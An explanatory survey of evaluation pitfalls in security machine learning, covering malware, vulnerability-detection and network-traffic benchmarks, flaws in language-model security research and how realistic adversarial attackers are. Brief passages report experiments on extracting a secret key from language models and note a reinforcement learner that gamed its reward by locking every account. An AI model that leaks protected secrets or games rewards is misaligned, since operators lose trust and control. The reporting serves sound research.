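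A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the label in a data set but has nothing to do with the security problem. If most attacks in a collection of network traffic come from one region, an intrusion detector may learn the region's IP addresses instead of what attacks look like. Explanation methods such as LRP can reveal such correlations. Researchers must first define what the system should learn, because a pattern can be a valid signal for one purpose and a shortcut for another. For example, the address of a criminal group's server helps to track that group, but not to recognise malware from anyone else.

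Biased parameter selection means that the final settings depend on the test data. A typical case is an intrusion detector whose developers choose the alarm threshold from the ROC curve of the test set. They could not do this on a real network, where the same threshold may perform much worse. Choosing the settings on a separate validation set solves the problem.

### Measuring performance

Without an appropriate baseline, readers cannot tell whether a new method is an improvement. A paper might compare a neural network for intrusion detection only with similar networks, even though fixed rules might do just as well. Arp and colleagues recommend also comparing new methods with simple models, methods that do not learn, and tools that automatically try many standard models.

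A performance measure is inappropriate if it hides what matters in use. If 1% of apps are malicious, a detector that never raises an alarm has an accuracy of 99%. Arp and colleagues give no general rule but advise choosing measures that help an operator, which for rare attacks usually means precision and recall (another name for the detection rate). Precision becomes misleading when the test set contains too much malware. For this case they suggest the Matthews correlation coefficient,

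MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)),

where TP and FP are the numbers of correct and false alarms, and TN and FN are the numbers of objects that the detector correctly and wrongly lets through. A detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% gets a better F₁ score when the share of malware in the test rises from 10% to 90%, but its MCC falls from 0.89 to 0.68. The coefficient is no substitute for a realistic test set, though. With 1% malware it would be only 0.65, so a test with 10% would still flatter the detector.

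The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of ignoring how rare attacks are when interpreting such figures. Suppose that one in 10,000 events on a network is an attack, and that a detector flags 99% of attacks and 1% of harmless events. A million events include 100 attacks, of which the detector flags 99. They also include 999,900 harmless events, of which it flags 9,999. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, or about one in a hundred. In general, if a share π of events are attacks, the share of alarms that are real is

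P = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR),

where TPR is the detection rate and FPR the false-positive rate. Raising the detection rate to 100% would add just one real alarm per million events. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%.

Axelsson pointed out this problem for intrusion detection in 2000. A ROC curve does not show it, because neither axis depends on π. Arp and colleagues recommend plotting precision against recall, looking at ROC curves only up to a tolerable false-positive rate, and stating how many false alarms an operator would have to handle.

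### From the laboratory to real use

In a lab-only evaluation, researchers test a system under artificial conditions and do not discuss its practical limits. A common example is website fingerprinting, an attack in which an eavesdropper guesses from encrypted traffic which website someone is visiting. Many researchers have tested it with a fixed list of websites over a short period, but real users visit many others, and websites change. Tests should reflect such changes as well as limits on memory and computing time. Ideally, researchers also put the system into operation, although they sometimes cannot for ethical or privacy reasons.

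A threat model is inappropriate if it leaves out attacks on the learning system itself. A malware detector that relies on a few features may do well in every ordinary test and still be easy to evade, as the attacks on Drebin showed. Arp and colleagues call for a precise threat model and an adaptive attacker, with white-box attacks where possible. They consider this a mandatory part of security research.

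### A review of 30 papers

To find out how common the pitfalls are, Arp and colleagues looked through ten years of papers from the four leading security conferences (ACM CCS, IEEE S&P, USENIX Security and NDSS) and chose 30 in which machine learning plays a prominent part. Six of these are about malware detection, and four each about network intrusion, vulnerability discovery and website fingerprinting. The other twelve cover subjects from binary code analysis to cheating in online games. The 30 papers include Drebin and TESSERACT, so they also reviewed their own work.

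Two reviewers from a pool of six read each paper independently. They rated each pitfall as present, partly present, not present or unclear from the text. They counted a paper as free of a pitfall if it had corrected the problem or limited its claims accordingly. A third reviewer helped settle disagreements, and doubtful cases received the milder rating. The group refined its criteria twice and then rechecked all finished reviews.

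Before settling disagreements, the group measured how consistent the ratings were with Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ the disagreement that chance would produce. The result was 0.832, and values above 0.8 count as reliable. The reviewers thus applied the criteria consistently, but they belonged to the group that had written them, and outsiders might judge some papers differently.

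| Pitfall | Papers with the pitfall fully present |
|---|---|
| Sampling bias | 60% |
| Data snooping | 57% |
| Lab-only evaluation | 47% |
| Inappropriate performance measures | 33% |
| Spurious correlations | 20% |
| Inappropriate baseline | 20% |
| Inappropriate threat model | 17% |
| Label inaccuracy | 10% |
| Biased parameter selection | 10% |
| Base-rate fallacy | 10% |

Including partial cases raises the figures to 90% of the papers for sampling bias, 73% for data snooping, and more than half for each of inappropriate measures, lab-only evaluations and inappropriate threat models. Every paper had at least three pitfalls, at least in part, and the papers discussed only 22% of all instances.

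Arp and colleagues then surveyed 135 researchers whose papers they had reviewed and received 49 answers, covering 13 of the 30 papers. Nearly all respondents found the catalogue helpful, and all agreed that their paper might have at least one pitfall. Their agreement with the specific findings averaged 63%. They saw an average of 2.77 pitfalls in their own work, close to the 2.8 per paper that the reviewers had rated as fully present. People who answered may have been more sympathetic than the rest.

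The respondents and the reviewers differed most clearly on the base-rate fallacy. In the survey, 77% said it occurs frequently in security papers, but the reviewers found it fully present in only three of the 30 papers they examined. The respondents may have been thinking of other papers or using the term more broadly than the reviewers did.

### App origin as a signal for malware

The review covers only how often the pitfalls occur. Arp and colleagues also examined how much they distort results in four fields, starting with Android malware. Many researchers take their apps from AndroZoo, a collection that then held more than 11 million apps from 18 sources. About 80% of these apps come from Google's store, but about 70% of those that at least ten virus scanners flag come from Chinese markets. Researchers who ignore this get a data set in which harmless and malicious apps come mostly from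 different places. The Drebin data have a similar bias.

The researchers built two data sets with the same 10,000 harmless apps from Google's store. They added 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese markets to one and 1,000 from Google's store to the other. They trained a linear classifier on each, once with Drebin's features and once with those of another detector, Opseqs.

| Measure | Drebin, Chinese malware | Drebin, Google malware | Opseqs, Chinese malware | Opseqs, Google malware |
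|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.4% | 98.0% | 97.2% | 94.8% |
| Precision | 96.8% | 93.0% | 82.2% | 71.3% |
| Detection rate | 96.4% | 84.6% | 88.3% | 73.4% |

With Drebin's features, the share of missed malware rose from 3.6% to 15.4%. Accuracy hardly changed because ten out of eleven apps were harmless, and even a detector that never raised an alarm would be 91% accurate. The address play.google.com was among the five strongest indicators of a harmless app, so the classifier had partly learned to recognise the store.

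This shortcut may not explain the whole difference. Malware in Google's store has passed Google's checks, so it may be harder to recognise anyway. The experiment also used only malware that at least ten scanners had flagged, although the paper's appendix lists such filtering as a form of data snooping. Both data sets share this flaw, so comparing them is still informative, but the detection rates are probably too high.

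### Brackets and commas as signs of a vulnerability

The second case study concerned the vulnerability detector VulDeePecker. Its data set contained 39,757 short pieces of code, 26% of them labelled as vulnerable. Arp and colleagues used LRP to find the ten most relevant tokens in each piece. Opening brackets were among them in 61% of cases and commas in 26%, although both are common in vulnerable and non-vulnerable code.

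They then trained a linear classifier that uses only groups of three neighbouring tokens and ignores their position in the code. At a false-positive rate of 2.9%, it found 96% of the vulnerable pieces, compared with 82% for VulDeePecker, which has 18 times as many parameters. VulDeePecker therefore probably didn't learn any more about the order of the commands than the simple model did. Its developers could have noticed this by trying such a baseline.

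Arp and colleagues also found that certain buffer sizes occurred almost only in code labelled as harmless. Of 116 buffers with room for 32 characters, 115 were in such code. This is weaker evidence against VulDeePecker than the brackets, because VulDeePecker replaces numbers with placeholders before training. For example, `new char[10+1]` becomes `new char[INT0+INT1]`, and the researchers write that the buffer size is then no longer recognisable. But if the decisive number is missing, nobody can tell from the remaining text whether the data fit into the buffer, and the label may no longer match the network's input.

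### Unused templates as a programmer's signature

For code attribution, Arp and colleagues used the Google Code Jam programs that Quiring and colleagues had used in their attack. Because the contest is timed, many participants paste a personal template into every solution, including functions they never call. A classifier can therefore identify programmers by their templates rather than their coding style.

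When the researchers removed unused code from the test programs, the accuracy of both Caliskan's and Abuhamad's methods fell by 48%. When they also removed it from the training programs and retrained the classifiers, accuracy was only 7% below its original level for Caliskan's method and 6% below for Abuhamad's.

The smaller drops, measured after retraining, better indicate how much the benchmark exaggerated the classifiers' performance. Changing only the test data removes information, but it also gives the classifier programs unlike those it learned from. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects for encrypted network traffic in *Shortcut in Generalization*. Overwriting the IP addresses only in the test data lowered the scores of two models by 11 to 13 points, and training on traffic without addresses restored almost all of the loss. In the authorship experiment, the large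 drop shows that the original classifiers relied on templates, but the results after retraining show that programmers also have a recognisable style without templates.

### An intrusion detector and a packet counter

The fourth case study tested Kitsune, an intrusion detector for small networked devices. It calculates 115 features for every packet and passes them through 13 neural networks. The test data, a 119-minute recording of network traffic, came from a simulated outbreak of the Mirai botnet, malicious software that takes over such devices. The network had three computers and nine other devices.

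Arp and colleagues compared Kitsune with the boxplot method, a textbook way to find outliers. They counted the packets in each ten-second window and calculated the quartiles Q₁ and Q₃ of normal traffic, the values below which a quarter and three quarters of the counts lie. A window is suspicious if its count is outside the range from

Q₁ − 1.5 · (Q₃ − Q₁) to Q₃ + 1.5 · (Q₃ − Q₁).

If normal windows had quartiles of 100 and 140 packets, for example, the method would raise an alarm below 40 or above 200.

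At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, counting packets detected 99.6% of the malicious traffic, while Kitsune detected 88.2%. Counting did so well because of the simulation, in which the number of packets changes drastically after 74 minutes and all normal activity seems to stop when the attack begins. The result shows that this recording cannot justify a complex detector. Arp and colleagues do not claim that their counter would detect Mirai on a real network, where the attack would be a tiny part of the traffic, or that Kitsune is useless against other attacks.

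### Which pitfalls researchers can avoid

Some pitfalls take little effort to avoid. A validation set prevents biased parameter selection, a short calculation prevents the base-rate fallacy, and adding a simple baseline takes one more experiment. In the survey, 62% of respondents said biased parameters and inappropriate measures are easy to avoid, and 46% said the same of the base-rate fallacy. They were less certain about data snooping, where 44% neither agreed nor disagreed.

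Researchers often cannot completely avoid sampling bias, inaccurate labels and artificial test conditions, because realistic attack data are scarce and some tests would endanger real users. Two of these three pitfalls are among the most frequent in the review, so the high numbers partly reflect how hard the field is, and not only carelessness. In *Taking the Red Pill*, a short magazine version of the review, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2023) advise researchers to mitigate what they can and openly acknowledge the rest. The reviewed papers discussed only 22% of the instances, which is harder to excuse than the instances themselves, because researchers can always acknowledge a problem.

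The percentages describe only these 30 papers, not security research as a whole. Arp and colleagues selected the papers for variety and successful use of machine learning, and concede that the selection has some bias. Even in a random sample, three affected papers out of 30 would be compatible with a true share anywhere between about 2% and 27%. Papers at less selective conferences may well have more problems, but the review did not cover them.

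The review also probably missed some cases, because the reviewers counted a pitfall only if it was clear from the paper or its accompanying code and data. Many papers did not explain how their authors had chosen the settings, and outsiders can rarely fill such gaps. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (Heye, Kindermann and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier study found code or data for only 298 of 744 AI papers from the same four conferences.

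A pitfall does not prove that a result is wrong. In the case studies, the damage was smallest for retrained attribution methods, at a few percent, and greatest for a benchmark that could no longer support its conclusion. Drebin's features still detected 85% of the malware from Google's store. Arp and colleagues chose the four cases from fields in which they had published, and their experiments did not measure the effect of data snooping, biased parameters, the base-rate fallacy or inappropriate threat models. The typical size of the error across all 30 papers remains unknown.

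### Has practice improved since 2022?

The catalogue has become a standard reference. Arp, Quiring and colleagues published a condensed version, *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (2024), in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists in all fields. The condensed version repeats the original figures and refers readers to the 2022 paper for the remedies. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a methods guide, recommends reading the catalogue before designing an experiment.

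Other researchers are trying to automate the review. Heye and colleagues gave papers to a small language model and compared its internal state with the states produced by prompts describing a flawed paper and a sound one. They used ten of the 30 reviewed papers to set up the method and the rest to test it. The method recognised seven pitfalls with 90% to 100% accuracy, but with about 20 test papers, a single error changes the accuracy by five percentage points. It did little better than guessing on biased parameters, because the original reviewers had rated most papers as unclear. The researchers could not test it on sampling bias and data snooping, the two most common pitfalls, because too few papers were free of them.

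Following the recommendations does not guarantee comparable results. In *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025), Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, including Arp, compared two Android data sets that they judged to meet both TESSERACT's rules and those of the catalogue. All five detectors in the study had higher F₁ scores on APIGraph than on Transcendent, although both data sets covered 2014 to 2018. APIGraph counts an app as malicious only if 15 scanners flag it, while Transcendent requires four, and malware that more scanners recognise may be easier to detect. APIGraph also takes its harmless apps from Google's store and its malware from the VirusShare collection, much like the biased data set in the 2022 case study.

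Chow and colleagues derived new recommendations from this comparison and found that 95% of the Android data sets they surveyed violate at least three of them. Differences of a few points between detectors tested on different data sets are therefore weak evidence of which detector is better. Most of the data sets' creators could not have known these recommendations, so the figure does not show that they ignored earlier advice.

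Research on encrypted traffic shows more clearly that an old pitfall persists. The 2022 paper had used IP addresses as its textbook example of a spurious correlation, and *Shortcut in Generalization* measured their effect four years later. Accuracy was 32 to 33 points higher when all source addresses in the test data also occurred in the training data than when none did. Masking addresses and port numbers reduced this gap to about 8 points. In another test, Yu and colleagues ensured that no device opened connections in both the training and test data. The F₁ score of YaTC, a modern pretrained model, fell from 78% to 23% on one data set and from 99% to 75% on another. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) describes a similar shortcut, in which timestamps in network packets identify mobile apps in one data set but fail once a system randomises them.

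Newer branches of security research have their own pitfalls. In *The Pitfalls of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cybersecurity*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) used a similar procedure to review 66 papers from 2018 to 2025. A reinforcement learning system learns from rewards by trial and error, and if the reward is badly chosen, it can learn to defend a network by locking every account. Each of the 66 papers had at least two of eleven pitfalls, and the average was 5.8. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) reports at least one pitfall in every paper it examined on language models in security.

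These counts cannot be compared with those of 2022 because the lists of pitfalls differ. A fair comparison would require applying the original criteria to a new sample from the same four conferences, which none of these studies did.

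## Evaluation errors in vulnerability detection and language-model research

In the 2022 review of pitfalls, a detector for software vulnerabilities turned out to rely partly on brackets and commas. Many newer detectors are language models trained on large amounts of code, and they score well on public benchmarks. In *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (2023), Risse and Böhme of MPI-SP in Bochum examined what these scores mean. They presented the paper at the 2024 USENIX Security Symposium.

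### Changes that should make no difference

Each of the six models in the study takes the source code of a single function and predicts whether it contains a vulnerability. Risse and Böhme rewrote functions in ten ways that leave their meaning unchanged, for example by renaming the function, reordering its parameters, or adding a comment or code that never runs. In an eleventh setting, they applied one of the ten at random to each function. None of these changes adds or removes a vulnerability, so a detector should give the same answer before and after.

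The researchers used two collections of labelled code. CodeXGLUE contains 26,400 C functions from the video software FFmpeg and the machine emulator Qemu. The other collection came from VulDeePecker, an older detector. With unchanged code, the models averaged 66% accuracy on CodeXGLUE and an F₁ score of 87% on VulDeePecker's data. The table shows by how many percentage points these scores changed.

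| Rewritten code | CodeXGLUE (accuracy) | VulDeePecker (F₁ score) |
|---|---|---|
| Test data only | −2.5 | −4.3 |
| Training and test data, same change | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| Training and test data, different changes | −3.2 | −5.9 |

Training on one kind of change made the models slightly worse at handling the others, so they had not learned to ignore irrelevant details in general. The average losses are small because some changes, such as extra white space, had almost no effect. Adding another function and a call to it lowered scores on CodeXGLUE by 2 to 18 points, depending on the model.

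Risse and Böhme then tested whether the models could tell a vulnerable function from its repaired version. They paired the vulnerable functions from CodeXGLUE with the developers' fixed versions. Average accuracy fell from 66% on the ordinary test to 43% on these pairs, and the best model reached 53%. A detector that always gives both versions the same answer would score 50%. On average, the models therefore swapped the two labels in more pairs than they labelled correctly, and the paper does not explain why. Training on such pairs raised accuracy to 60% on new pairs, but those models scored only 56% on the ordinary test.

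Wrong labels account for only part of the problem. In a sample of 100 functions labelled as vulnerable, Risse and Böhme found a vulnerability in 68, found none in 23, and could not decide about the other nine. A perfect detector would call both versions of a mislabelled function harmless and be marked wrong on one of them, but it would still score at least 84%.

### A function that is safe or unsafe depending on its caller

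Even a much better model could fail at this task, because a single function often does not contain the answer. This C function calculates the size of each part when a program splits a block of data:

```
int part_size(int size, int parts) {
    return size / parts;
}
```

Two programs use it differently:

```
// Program A
if (parts > 0)
    n = part_size(size, parts);

// Program B
n = part_size(size, read_number(file));
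```

Suppose programs A and B contain the same function, which divides by a number read from a file. Program A checks that the number isn't zero before calling the function, so it is safe. Program B doesn't check, so an attacker can crash it by putting a zero in the file. A detector that sees only the function must give the same answer for both programs, so it will be wrong about one of them. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) describes a real case of this kind in the machine-learning software TensorFlow.

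Researchers surveyed 81 papers on learned vulnerability detection from twelve leading conferences and journals between 2020 and 2024. In 88% of them, the task was to judge functions in isolation. To find out how often a function can be judged this way, two of the researchers spent more than 150 hours examining 300 functions labelled as vulnerable, 100 each from BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul.

Only 151 of the functions were the actual source of a vulnerability. Developers had often changed the others to tidy the code or because a fix elsewhere required it. For all 151, the researchers needed information from outside the function, usually the values a caller passes to it or the behaviour of another function it calls. For 82 of 90 functions labelled as harmless, they also managed to invent a context that would make the function vulnerable.

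For Devign, the source of the CodeXGLUE functions, 47 of the 100 labels were correct, compared with 68 in the earlier check. At that rate, a perfect detector would score about 74% on the pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, still far above the models' 43%.

A function on its own can still provide useful evidence. A division without a check is riskier than one with a check, and a detector could use this to decide which functions a person should examine first. But a benchmark with only yes-or-no answers counts a reasonable suspicion as an error if the caller is safe.

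High scores can also come from irrelevant patterns. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier using only how often each word occurs in a function, ignoring word order. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop.

| Collection | Best published F₁ score | F₁ score with word counts |
|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 96% | 86% |
| Devign | 68% | 62% |
| DiverseVul | 48% | 11% |

On BigVul and Devign, a model can come close to the best results using only word counts, which don't capture what the code does. Word counts alone fall well short on DiverseVul, so the best detector there must use something more, though not necessarily signs of a vulnerability. Risse and colleagues call spurious correlations the only plausible explanation for the detectors' good performance, but concede elsewhere in the paper that they have not proved it.

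### Measuring the effect of irrelevant features

Researchers also call the irrelevant features behind spurious correlations confounders. In *Broken Promises* (2023), Imgrund, Ganz and colleagues studied confounders that arise from coding style, control flow structure and the choice of names. If most vulnerable functions in a collection come from one project, for instance, a model can learn to treat that project's style as a sign of vulnerability. The researchers worked at the software company SAP, TU Berlin and the Max Planck Institute in Bochum.

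In one of their examples, the detector LineVul correctly flagged a vulnerable function from the scripting language PHP but attributed the flaw to a harmless line that fills a matrix with zeros. Three symbols from that line had occurred together 198 times in vulnerable training functions and 67 times in harmless ones. The actual flaw, a few lines later, was an unchecked conversion of a value. When the researchers wrote some of the numbers in another notation, LineVul classified the function as harmless, although the flaw was still there.

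To measure the effect across a whole test set, Imgrund and colleagues rewrite the code in several ways a. They then compare the detector's average performance on these versions with its performance P₀ on the original code:

c = (Σ P(Y | C, a) · P(a) − P₀) / P₀.

Here P(Y | C, a) is how well the detector predicts the label Y from version a, which has the same causal features C as the original. The weight P(a) reflects how natural that version is according to a generative language model. Suppose a detector scores 0.85 on the original code, 0.80 on a reformatted version with weight 0.5, 0.60 on a version with new names and weight 0.3, and 0.50 on a reorganised version with weight 0.2. The weighted average for the three versions is 0.68, so c = (0.68 − 0.85)/0.85 = −20%. A detector without confounders would have c = 0.

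Imgrund and colleagues report losses of up to 30% for the models of the time. Neural networks that process code as a graph of connected statements were less affected than language models. The best remedy overall was to convert all code to a standard form before passing it to a language model. This removes many irrelevant differences from the input, whereas a model trained on rewritten code has to learn to ignore them. But the conversion removes only the differences its designers thought of, and it did not eliminate the confounders completely.

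### Counting loops instead of understanding code

In Berlin, where the TELLY project tests the limits of learned vulnerability detection, Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025) compared language models with 23 simple measurements, including the number of loops, `goto` statements and memory operations in a function. Their paper, *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, uses PrimeVul, a collection of 224,533 functions of which only 2.7% are vulnerable. PrimeVul's training data are older than its test data.

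| Method | F₁ score |
|---|---|
| UniXcoder, the best language model in the test | 20.7% |
| Classifier with 23 code metrics | 20.3% |
| GPT-4o, a general-purpose model | 5.3% |
| Guessing | 4.4% |

Even a classifier that used a single metric achieved more than 90% of the best language models' performance. When the researchers changed a metric's value, the models' predictions tended to shift by a corresponding amount. Complexity is a reasonable warning sign because complicated code is easier to get wrong, but it does not identify the flaw. Weissberg and colleagues recommend such metrics as a standard baseline for new detectors.

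The weakness also matters outside the benchmarks. According to *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning Based Vulnerability Detection* (2025), detectors with reported scores of up to 99% did worse on entire code bases than on only the code changed by a repair. Some researchers now give detectors more context, as in *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026), which follows code across several functions. Others continue to improve detectors for single functions, as in *Mitigating fix reversal* (2026).

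### Nine pitfalls in research with language models

*Chasing Shadows*, a December 2025 review of security research with language models, covers vulnerability detection among other subjects. Its lead researchers were Jonathan Evertz of CISPA and Niklas Risse of MPI-SP. The other 13 came from CISPA, MPI-SP, KIT, Ruhr University Bochum, TU Wien, Sapienza University of Rome and the company fbeta. They included Arp, Quiring and Wressnegger, who had worked on the 2022 catalogue.

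The team searched four security and four software engineering conferences for papers from 2023 and 2024. They found more than 1,000 candidates and kept all 72 in which a language model was essential to the work. Two reviewers judged each paper independently and then discussed their disagreements. The table lists the nine pitfalls and the number of papers in which each was fully present.

| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Papers |
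|---|---|---|
| Model ambiguity | The paper does not identify the exact version of the model. | 53 |
| Data leakage | The model learns from test data or from information that would not be available in practice. | 15 |
| Surrogate fallacy | Researchers extend findings from one model to others that they have not tested. | 14 |
| Context truncation | The input is too long for the model, which receives only part of it. | 14 |
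| Prompt sensitivity | Researchers use one fixed or unsuitable prompt, although another wording could change the result. | 13 |
| Model collapse | A model learns from the output of other models and inherits their errors. | 10 |
| Inaccurate generated labels | A language model labels the data, and nobody checks the labels. | 8 |
| Spurious correlations | The model learns patterns that have nothing to do with the task. | 4 |
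| Data poisoning | Researchers train on internet data without checking for manipulation. | 3 |

The reviewers also recorded partial cases and likely cases that they could not prove. Including these raises the counts to 62 papers for model ambiguity, 47 for data leakage and 34 for the surrogate fallacy. The finding that no paper was free of pitfalls rests largely on missing version details, which make an experiment hard to repeat but do not make its findings wrong. The papers discussed only 15.7% of all pitfall instances, and none discussed model ambiguity.

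The reviewers agreed moderately, with an average Fleiss' kappa of 0.55 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the counts for individual pitfalls are less certain than the overall finding.

### How much the pitfalls change results

The team ran experiments on five of the pitfalls. To test model ambiguity, they repeated a study of hate speech detection that had named its model only as "GPT-4". One version of GPT-4 found 82% of the hateful posts, while a later preview version found 41%.

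In another test, a model had to keep a password-like key secret during 1,000 attempts to extract it. The attempts succeeded 4.6% of the time against one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% against the next. For one copy of CodeLlama, compressing each weight to two bits raised the success rate from 18% to 70%. These differences also illustrate the surrogate fallacy, since results for one version of a model did not hold for another.

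To test the effect of data leakage, the researchers trained a code model on three vulnerability collections and added part of the test data to the training data. Adding 20% raised the F₁ score by 8 to 11 points, and the score kept rising almost linearly as they added more.

They then looked for real leakage by giving seven models the first half of each of 100 repair descriptions and 100 functions from PrimeVul. No model completed any of them, even approximately. This does not rule out leakage, since a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it. But the result is a reason for caution about the review's figure of 47 papers, because 27 of them were only likely cases.

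Context truncation affects many vulnerability detectors. In each of the three collections, between 42% and 65% of the vulnerable functions were longer than 512 tokens. Eight of the 15 papers on vulnerability detection used at least one model that could process no more than 512 tokens. The researchers measured only function length, so the effect of truncation on detection rates remains unknown.

To study model collapse, the researchers trained a small code model on 50,000 Python samples, had it generate a new set, trained the next model on that set, and repeated this for ten generations. The output became steadily less like the original code, as measured with the original model. The test was severe because each new generation learned only from the previous one's output.

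### Weak benchmarks and the abilities of current models

These studies do not show that language models are unable to find vulnerabilities. If a benchmark has wrong labels and leaves out necessary context, a model may score well by using shortcuts or badly because the questions are unanswerable. The models were also much weaker than today's. The six that Risse and Böhme tested had at most 222 million parameters, and the strongest general-purpose model in the Berlin comparison was GPT-4o. Applying those results to current models without new tests would be a surrogate fallacy.

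*Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) tested six systems, using models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM 5.2, on 132 real business-logic vulnerabilities. A program with such a flaw runs as written but allows something it should forbid, such as one customer reading another's invoices. Together, the systems found 63 of the vulnerabilities in at least one test setting. The average system found about 28, or 21%.

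The systems' discovery rate was 11.7 points higher for access-control flaws than for other flaws. It was 15.3 points lower for flaws that require an understanding of what the code is meant to do. Word counts are unlikely to explain the successes, because recognising a business-logic flaw usually depends on rules that are not visible in a single function. The figures cover only discoveries, and an operator would also need to know how many false alarms the systems raised.

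Risse and colleagues suggested a stricter test in which the model must produce an input that triggers the vulnerability in the real program. Developers can run this input, so the result does not depend on anyone's labels. If the vulnerability was previously unknown, the model cannot have memorized it from a published report.

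## How realistic are the attackers in adversarial machine learning?

The 2022 catalogue of pitfalls criticises researchers who ignore attacks on the learning system itself. Others have complained that researchers who do study such attacks assume attackers nobody meets in practice. These attackers know every weight of the model, make changes too small to notice, pay nothing for their attempts and face a single model with no other defences.

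### Small changes and knocked-over stop signs

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, examined this complaint for image recognition. All but one of them worked at Google Brain. They found well over fifty papers on defences that used nearly the same rules. The attacker receives a randomly chosen input x with the correct label y and looks for the small change δ that causes the largest error L:

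maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The researchers then report how often the model still answers correctly. Gilmer and colleagues asked which real attackers would have to obey these rules, and sorted attackers by the inputs they are free to submit.

| What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes that nobody can see | No convincing example |
| A given input with any changes that preserve its content | A pirated boxing match that has to pass a copyright filter |
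| Any input that seems harmless to a person | An advertisement with a hidden command for a voice assistant |
| Any input with a certain content or function | Spam, or malware that still works |
| Any input at all | A mask that unlocks a stolen phone |

People who watch a pirated boxing match don't mind if the picture is cropped, so the attacker has no reason to keep the changes invisible. The distance ‖δ‖ is also a poor measure of what people notice. A one-pixel shift is barely visible but can change a large share of the pixel values considerably.

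Their best-known example concerns self-driving cars. Other researchers had calculated stickers that make a car misread a stop sign, but an attacker could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Either works every time and requires no knowledge of machine learning. The car has to cope with missing signs anyway, because wind also blows them over.

This criticism applies to only some of the work in Braunschweig, Berlin and Bochum. Gilmer and colleagues exempted much of the older research on spam, malware and network intrusion. They did object to malware studies that allow only a few changes to the feature vector, but the later transplantation attack on Drebin has no such limit. The Bochum attacks on speech recognition are more open to the criticism. Hiding a command helps an attacker only if somebody is there to hear it and the device does not confirm it aloud, for example by announcing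 that it has unlocked the door. Otherwise, the attacker could play the command openly.

### Evidence from companies

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for evidence of what attackers do in practice. The team included researchers and people from industry. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples.

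The researchers then obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to check by hand. The vast majority were simply unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found tricks that attackers have used for decades.

This evidence can miss successful attacks. The evasion attack by Biggio and colleagues minimizes the detector's score, so a successful page would look clearly harmless to the detector and never reach the experts. A public database likewise contains only incidents that somebody noticed. The team concedes in its slides that it cannot yet prove the claim in its title.

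A second case study describes Facebook's spam detection, where attackers have to get past several layers rather than fool a single model. The first layers block mass attempts, including attacks that rely on many queries. Facebook uses deep learning mostly in the last layer, which few events reach. The system responds after a delay, and its response depends on all the layers, so attackers can't easily tell which part stopped them.

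The third case is a 2021 contest in which teams had to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries but submitted their solution last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. The winners' attack was more efficient by the usual measure, the number of queries, but they may have spent more working time on it.

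Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 1,549 papers from the four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 88 dealt with adversarial machine learning, and 78 of those considered only deep learning. Three gave a cost in dollars, and none measured human effort. The researchers want threat models to cover the whole system and the attacker's working time. They also see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common.

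### The Dagstuhl seminar and the view from practice

According to its website, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* was conceived shortly after a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, that most of its authors had attended. Rieck organised the seminar in July 2022 with Battista Biggio, Nicholas Carlini and Pavel Laskov. Dagstuhl's web page for the seminar, *Security of Machine Learning*, lists the paper among the results. Rieck did not co-write it, and his own talk and working group dealt with explanation methods. The paper's critique came from within the field. One of its authors, Fabio Pierazzi, had led the work on the Drebin transplantation attack, whose attacker knows every weight of the detector.

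The seminar report *Security of Machine Learning*, by Biggio, Carlini and colleagues, suggests why researchers keep using artificial tests. Companies rarely give them access to real systems, and testing without permission can cause legal trouble. Once a company fixes a flaw, nobody can repeat the experiment, so papers on real products get few citations.

Another working group discussed how to measure the resources an attack requires and concluded that the number of queries is the most useful general measure, because other resources are hard to quantify. Two of its members, David Freeman of Facebook and Kevin Roundy of NortonLifeLock, later co-wrote the paper in which they called the number of queries an insufficient measure.

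Kathrin Grosse, then at the University of Cagliari, presented two studies in which she and her colleagues interviewed 15 people who work with machine learning in companies and surveyed another 139. Some reported real cases of poisoning and evasion, though neither seemed frequent. About a third of the interviewees were concerned about such attacks, but companies often gave them little attention compared with access control or encryption. Many respondents also confused attacks on a model with attacks on the software around it.

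People who said they knew more about the subject were more worried about every attack in the survey. A lack of concern is therefore weak evidence that the danger is small. But these respondents' concern may come from reading research papers rather than from seeing attacks.

### Why researchers assume a strong attacker

Once a company releases a defence, attackers can study it for as long as they like. A test against today's typical attackers is weak evidence that the defence will withstand better methods developed later. Researchers therefore assume the worst case, and a defence that withstands it should also withstand weaker attackers with the same aims and the same freedom to change the input.

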